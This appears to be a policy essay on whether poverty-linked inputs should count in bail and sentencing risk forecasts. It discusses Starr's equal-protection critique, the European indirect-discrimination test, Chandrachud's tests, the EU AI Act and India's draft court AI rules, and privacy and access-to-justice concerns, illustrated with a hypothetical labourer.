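In 2014 the American law professor Starr argued in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* that courts violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection when they base sentences on risk scores that include demographic and socio-economic facts. If two people have the same crime and the same record, but one gets a higher score for being unemployed and therefore a longer sentence, that person serves extra time because of what other unemployed people did. Starr calls this "otherwise-condemned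 discrimination, sanitized by scientific language". A judge who openly added six months because a defendant was poor would cause outrage, but a score can have the same effect without anyone noticing.

Pacific Standard's *Punished for Being Poor* connects the argument to *Bearden v. Georgia*, in which the US Supreme Court held that the state could not revoke a man's probation just because he had lost his job and could not pay a fine. The labourer's position is similar, since he would go home if he had the money. But *Bearden* was about punishing someone for failing to pay, while a risk score treats poverty as evidence of future behaviour, so the case does not settle whether poverty may count in a legal forecast.

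Starr also makes several claims about the tools themselves:

- Their predictions about individuals are very imprecise.
- There is no compelling evidence that they beat judges' informal predictions.
- Less discriminatory tools would probably work as well.
- They answer the wrong question. A judge needs to know how a particular sentence would change the risk of reoffending, and the score gives only the risk.

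The first claim is the weakest. A 40% score can be accurate for a group and still leave each member's future uncertain, but so can any score based only on criminal records. The last claim is the strongest, and it also applies to bail. A judge who hears that the labourer might miss court still doesn't know whether a reminder would get him to attend.

Starr also ran a randomised experiment with fictional cases, which suggested that risk scores make people give more weight to reoffending and less to other considerations. This is consistent with the later experiment in which judges became harsher towards a labourer after seeing risk information.

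Critics can reply that leaving out useful facts makes predictions less accurate, and that other inputs will still carry much of the same information. A developer could remove those inputs too, but even a criminal record can reflect poverty if someone pleaded guilty to get out of jail. Removing every trace of poverty would leave very little to predict from. Starr does not demand this, and writes in *Sentencing, by the Numbers* (The New York Times, 2014) that the problem "isn't risk assessment per se" but scores based on demographics and socio-economic facts.

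The argument is most convincing when applied to punishment. It is much weaker against a forecast meant to find people who need a surety, because such a forecast has to detect a lack of money.

### Allowing it with a justification

European law has a test for rules that look neutral but hurt one group more than others. A rule is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies it can show that:

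1. it has a legitimate aim,
2. it actually helps to achieve that aim,
3. nothing less harmful would work as well, and
4. the benefit is in proportion to the harm.

Suppose that 100 people in a jail will stay there because they cannot find a surety, and a legal aid office wants to identify them. A tool without socio-economic inputs finds 50, and adding income and neighbourhood raises this to 80. But asking each prisoner whether anyone could stand surety finds 78. The aim is legitimate and the extra inputs work, but they are hard to justify when a single question does almost as well.

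If a judge refused the labourer bail because of his 60%, the justification would fail at the first step. Courts have often detained people like him, but that is not a legitimate reason to detain him.

The test protects only certain groups, and poor people are often not among them. European equality directives cover traits such as ethnicity, sex and religion, so a neighbourhood score usually becomes a problem because of who lives there. The European Convention on Human Rights is broader and lists "property" among its grounds. India's Constitution lists religion, race, caste, sex and place of birth as prohibited grounds of discrimination, but not income. The Indian Supreme Court recognised indirect discrimination in *Lt. Col. Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021), a case about women army officers. The court asked whether a rule affects one group disproportionately and whether it reinforces that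 group's disadvantage. A labourer might get further with this argument if he could show that the tool also disadvantages his caste.

Nobody can apply the test to poor people unless someone records income, and data protection rules can make this harder. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft published for comment in June, forbid AI systems that perpetuate or amplify bias based on economic status. They also require each system to collect only the personal data strictly necessary for its purpose. If a court does not count checking for bias as part of that purpose, it may lack the data it needs to obey the rule against bias.

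A July 2026 amendment to the European Union's AI Act extends the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The change mainly helps with specially protected data, such as ethnicity and health. Income is not in that category, so an auditor needs only an ordinary legal basis to use it.

The main worry about this second view is that organisations will use the inputs first and justify them later, if ever. OxRec scored people's neighbourhoods for about eight years without adequate justification. Requiring someone to show that an input is needed before a tool can use it would mostly solve this, but it would delay some useful tools.

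### Using it only to help

A forecast can be a good reason to pay someone's bus fare even when it is a bad reason to jail him. If a paralegal visits the labourer because of the 60% forecast and he turns out to have a surety, the paralegal has wasted an hour. If a judge refuses him bail because of the forecast, a similar mistake could keep him in jail for months.

Many kinds of help do not need a forecast. Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants, a text reminder costs 1 rupee and a return bus ticket costs 200. Reminding everyone would cost 1,000 rupees, so there is no point in deciding who needs it most. Bus tickets for everyone would cost 200,000 rupees, but tickets for the 250 people who live furthest away would cost 50,000, and the court needs only addresses to identify them. Forecasts are more useful for expensive help that is hard to allocate, such as a lawyer's time.

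The information could also be used against the people it is meant to help. A list of people who need reminders also shows who might miss court, and a prosecutor could ask to see it. Someone who misses a hearing after getting a free ticket may also look worse than someone who never got one. A legal aid office could reduce these risks by keeping its forecasts away from the court and deleting them when the case ends. The law would also have to stop prosecutors from using them.

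If an office has only 50 places for 200 people who need them, people with low scores may also be left without a lawyer. Anyone refused because of a low score should be able to ask for a review, even though the office only meant to help.

### Keeping forecasts away from liberty

DY Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, would keep probability scores out of bail decisions whatever inputs they use. Jha, in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*, reports five tests for AI in courtrooms that Chandrachud proposed in a speech on 28 November 2026:

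1. Humans keep control of judicial decisions.
2. Courts do not use AI probability scores in matters of personal liberty.
3. Courts tell litigants whenever they use AI in their cases.
4. The technology reaches people without digital access.
5. Secure systems and sovereign databases protect sensitive court data.

A tool that fails any of them should not be used in court. According to IANS's *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026), Chandrachud still sees a role for AI in transcription, translation and listing cases, and thinks its best use in court is "the boring one".

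Shekhar and Shyam (2026), in *Commitments Without Architecture*, give a constitutional reason for a ban. Article 21 of the Indian Constitution protects personal liberty and, with it, the right to a meaningful hearing. If an accused person cannot see or challenge the factors behind a score, a decision that relies on the score is not properly reasoned, even if the score was only advisory. This is a good argument against secret formulas, but a developer could answer it by publishing the formula.

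Another objection, which publication would not answer, is that the 60% summarises what happened to other people. The labourer can bring evidence that he has attended every hearing so far, but he cannot change how judges treated earlier labourers.

Judges already make forecasts. A judge who worries that someone will abscond is estimating a probability, perhaps from the same job and address that a tool would use, and nobody can test that estimate. This is a better reason to study judges' past decisions than to give judges scores. Researchers could still study those decisions under Chandrachud's tests, because studying closed cases does not decide anyone's liberty.

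The tests also leave some difficult cases. DW reports that the judge who consulted ChatGPT during a 2023 bail hearing was considering a murder charge and asked how bail law treats assaults involving cruelty. The judge refused bail and disclosed the question in the written order. The disclosure satisfies the third test, and an answer about the law is not a probability score, but the answer could still have influenced the bail decision.

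### Could risk tools reduce the number of undertrials?

The best argument against a ban is the size of India's undertrial population. Low risk scores might give judges some protection from blame and so make them more willing to release people, as may have happened in Virginia.

Even small improvements would matter. About 1.5 million undertrials got bail in 2024. If each had left jail five days earlier, the number inside on a typical day would have been lower by

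1,500,000 × 5 ÷ 365 ≈ 20,500,

or about 5.5% of the undertrial population.

Risk scores may not be the way to gain those five days, though. In Virginia, greater harshness towards people with high scores offset greater leniency towards people with low ones, and a low score does not provide the labourer with a surety. Faster hearings or quick help with sureties would gain the five days.

A court could try to keep this effect from making decisions harsher by showing judges only low scores. But if 60 of every 100 files are marked "low risk", judges will soon guess that the other 40 scored higher.

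Supporters also hope forecasting tools would make bail more consistent. Bar and Bench's *Dilemmas of applying AI to the bail justice delivery system* agrees that Indian bail decisions need more consistency, but points out that the Supreme Court has repeatedly told judges to decide each application on its own facts, and quotes a ruling that there can be no "inexorable formula" for bail. It also quotes a recommendation to list all applications from the same police case before one judge, which would make decisions more consistent without forecasting.

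A case for risk tools in India can therefore be made, but it is unproven. It would be stronger if a trial of the tools showed that judges released more people and that few of those released missed court. The draft Indian rules would prevent such a trial in live cases.

### The same 60% for three readers

| View | The labourer | The legal aid office | The judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave poverty out | Gets a less accurate warning | May miss people who need a surety | Sees only a score without the four inputs |
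| Justify it | Can see it if the inputs clearly improve the warning | Can use it if simpler questions would not do as well | Cannot use it, because past detentions are no ground for a new one |
| Use it only to help | Can see it with advice on what to do next | Can use it to offer help | Cannot see it |
| Do not forecast liberty | Chandrachud's tests do not cover this use; a stricter version would withhold it | The tests do not cover it unless the office is acting for a court | Cannot see it |

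None of the four views supports showing this judge the forecast as it stands. Someone who favours risk tools should agree, because the judge would need the labourer's chance of missing court, which this forecast does not estimate.

The legal aid office has the strongest case for seeing a forecast that takes poverty into account. Whether to show it to the labourer is a harder question, because he has the most to gain from an accurate warning but may also be the most easily discouraged. It would be better to give him separate forecasts of whether the judge will grant bail and whether he can meet the conditions, since only the second can give him a reason to look for a surety.

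### The European rules

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and puts extra duties on others that it calls high-risk. One ban, in force since February 2025, covers AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not apply if the system supports a human assessment that already relies on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

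That exception covers most tools used after an arrest. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a prison that predicts reoffending from criminal records, violence in prison or socio-economic data. The Commission treats this as high-risk rather than banned because the prisoners have already been convicted or are held on suspicion of an offence. This seems lenient, since evidence that someone committed one crime does not show that his income is a fair guide to whether he will commit another.

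Two high-risk categories are relevant. One covers tools that help police and similar authorities assess the risk of offending, and the European Commission also gives a criminal court's risk tool as an example. The other covers tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* puts a system that finds similar past cases and suggests an outcome in the second category. A court tool that produced the labourer's 60% would probably belong there too. A tool in either category stays there even if a human makes the final decision.

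The duties for these systems include checks on accuracy and on risks to fundamental rights. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains that the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The regulation that postponed them came into force on 27 July 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The classification guidelines are still a draft with no timetable for adoption, and they will not bind courts even when final, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes.

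**Does a simple formula count as AI?** The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. Separate Commission guidelines from February 2025 exclude some uses of established methods, such as linear and logistic regression, because those uses do not go beyond basic data processing. The argument for counting the formula as AI is that a computer learned its weights from data, which is what people usually mean by machine learning.

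A person could calculate an OxRec score by hand, so OxRec may not count as AI under the Act. If it does not, the Act's ban and high-risk duties do not apply to it. They might apply if a developer replaced the formula with a random forest that used the same 13 answers, though the labourer would have just as much reason to care about his score in either case. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply to the formula, and the Dutch inspectors relied on both.

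### The Indian and American rules

India's draft rules on bail forecasts are much stricter than the EU's. They would ban courts from using AI "for any purpose" to score a person's chance of offending or missing court, and no authority could relax that ban. They would also bar courts from using tools that predict the outcome of a dispute.

Because the ban covers any purpose, a court could not use an AI score even to decide who gets a bus ticket. The ban is broader than it needs to be, but this probably does little harm, since a court can remind everyone of their court dates and use distance to decide who gets help with travel. A calculator that compares the time someone has served with the legal limit should still be allowed, because it does not predict behaviour.

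The rules had not taken effect by late November 2026, when the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described them as a draft. Each High Court's chief justice would decide when they take effect there. In the meantime, some courts have their own rules. Kerala has a policy, and the Gujarat High Court has one that prohibits AI in judicial decisions, bail and sentencing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Using AI In The Courts*.

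US rules vary by state. Idaho has one of the strongest transparency rules. Since 2019, it has required the data and documents behind pretrial risk tools to be open to public inspection and has let defendants review how their own scores were calculated. Developers cannot refuse by claiming a trade secret. Colorado's 2024 AI law covered systems that help decide who gets legal services, but lawmakers postponed it to June 2026, and its form at the end of the year is unconfirmed.

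### An assistant sold to the public

Most of these rules depend on who uses the tool, so they largely do not cover an app that the labourer's family downloads. The European Commission states that tools for parties and their lawyers are outside the high-risk category for courts, because parties do not act on a court's behalf. India's draft applies to the work of courts and tribunals. The table assumes that the forecasting tool counts as AI.

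| Who uses the forecast | EU AI Act | India's draft court rules |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Banned |
| Public legal aid office | Possibly high-risk, if legal aid counts as an essential public service | Probably not covered |
| Defence lawyer | Outside the courts category | Forecast not covered; must disclose AI used for court documents |
| Defendant with an app | Outside the courts category; the app must make clear that it is AI | Forecast not covered; must disclose AI used for court documents |

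The European duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026. The ban on predicting crime from a profile is not limited to public authorities, so it may cover consumer apps too. But it should not apply to an app that forecasts detention, because that app predicts what a court will do.

The Indian disclosure rule could apply to the labourer himself. Choudhury reports in *Supreme Court and AI* that it covers AI tools used by any party or legal representative. If the labourer's nephew drafts a bail application with a free app, the family may not know they have to tell the court.

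In the United States, only licensed lawyers can practise law, and each state sets its own definition of legal practice. An app that gives advice about a particular case could break these rules, while one that gives general information usually would not. A personal bail forecast is somewhere in between. The rules protect people from bad advice, but they could also stop an app from giving the labourer the bail forecast he needs.

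### When a forecast discourages a valid application

A low percentage is rarely a good reason not to apply for bail. Suppose the labourer's trial is 180 days away and he has only a 10% chance of release. Applying is still worth

10% × 180 = 18 days

of freedom on average. If legal aid is free and he is already in jail, an application costs him very little.

There are exceptions. In India a second application generally needs some change in circumstances, so a weak application now could hurt his chances next month. A lawyer might advise waiting until the police finish their investigation. An assistant should therefore help him decide when to apply and with what evidence, rather than only giving him a percentage.

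If the labourer gives up because of a bad forecast, he may have nobody to complain to. India's draft provides a complaints process, but Shekhar and Shyam point out that it covers only harm from prohibited uses of AI in court. In their example, a court's translation tool mistranslates someone's documents. That person cannot use the process because the tool is permitted, and most affected people cannot afford to go to a higher court. Shekhar and Shyam propose opening the process to anyone harmed by AI in a proceeding, but this would not help the labourer if his forecast came from a private app.

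### Exposing income and literacy

To produce its forecast, the assistant has to collect data showing that the labourer earns little, can hardly read and badly wants to get out of jail. A fraudster selling fake sureties would pay for a list of such people. A prosecutor could also use the labourer's answers against him, for example by citing his moves from one building site to another as evidence that he could flee.

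He could safely tell a lawyer the same things, because lawyers have a duty of confidentiality. A company that runs an app usually has no equivalent duty, and he may not know that.

Developers can avoid much of this risk by collecting less personal information. Asking "Could you or your family raise 10,000 rupees?" is more useful for finding a surety than asking about monthly income, and it reveals less. The app could also calculate on the phone and delete the answers afterwards. Auditors would still need some of this information, so the company could ask a sample of users to volunteer it. Poor and frightened people may be less likely to agree, however.

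### Challenging a forecast

A person might want to challenge a wrong fact, such as an old address, or a generalisation, such as the claim that people from his district are more likely to miss court. Showing him the data the tool holds about him helps him challenge only the wrong fact.

Eric Loomis, the man in the Wisconsin COMPAS case, could not examine how the tool produced his score. Idaho's rule would have given him much more information. India's draft requires explanations that people can understand without technical knowledge, but a written explanation is no use to someone who cannot read it. To have a real chance of challenging a forecast, the labourer would probably need someone to read him the explanation and a lawyer who can argue about it.

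Audits could find faults that no single defendant would notice. India's draft requires an audit at least once a year, but keeps audits in-house and forbids sharing source code or datasets with outsiders. Auditors who see only a tool's outputs can tell whether its errors fall mainly on certain communities or economic groups if someone has recorded which group each person belongs to, although Shekhar and Shyam argue that they cannot. They may still be unable to find the cause. Outside inspectors found OxRec's swapped formulas by reading the code, which supports Shekhar and Shyam's proposal to give accredited external auditors confidential access.

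### Two tiers of legal help

The legal scholar Drew Simshaw warned in *Access to A.I. Justice* (2022) that AI could leave the legal system with two tiers. By his account, poor people might be stuck with inferior automated help, or only expensive law firms might be able to use the best tools. AI might also change so little that many people still could not afford any help.

In the first case, the graduate would have a lawyer who uses AI, and the labourer would have only the AI. Defenders of public apps reply that many people have no lawyer now, so even a mediocre app would be an improvement. Whether they are right depends partly on how many people use the app instead of a lawyer they could have had.

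Suppose that 50 of every 100 prisoners currently reach a legal aid lawyer. Of those with a lawyer, 70% get released, compared with 40% of those without one. An app by itself would raise the 40% to 50%. After the app appears, 20 of the people without a lawyer use it, and 10 of those who would have found a lawyer rely on the app instead. Then:

- releases gained = 20 × (50% − 40%) = 2,
- releases lost = 10 × (70% − 50%) = 2.

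The app helps twice as many people as it harms, but the number of releases does not change. If it also showed users how to reach a free lawyer, and even a few did, more people would be released.
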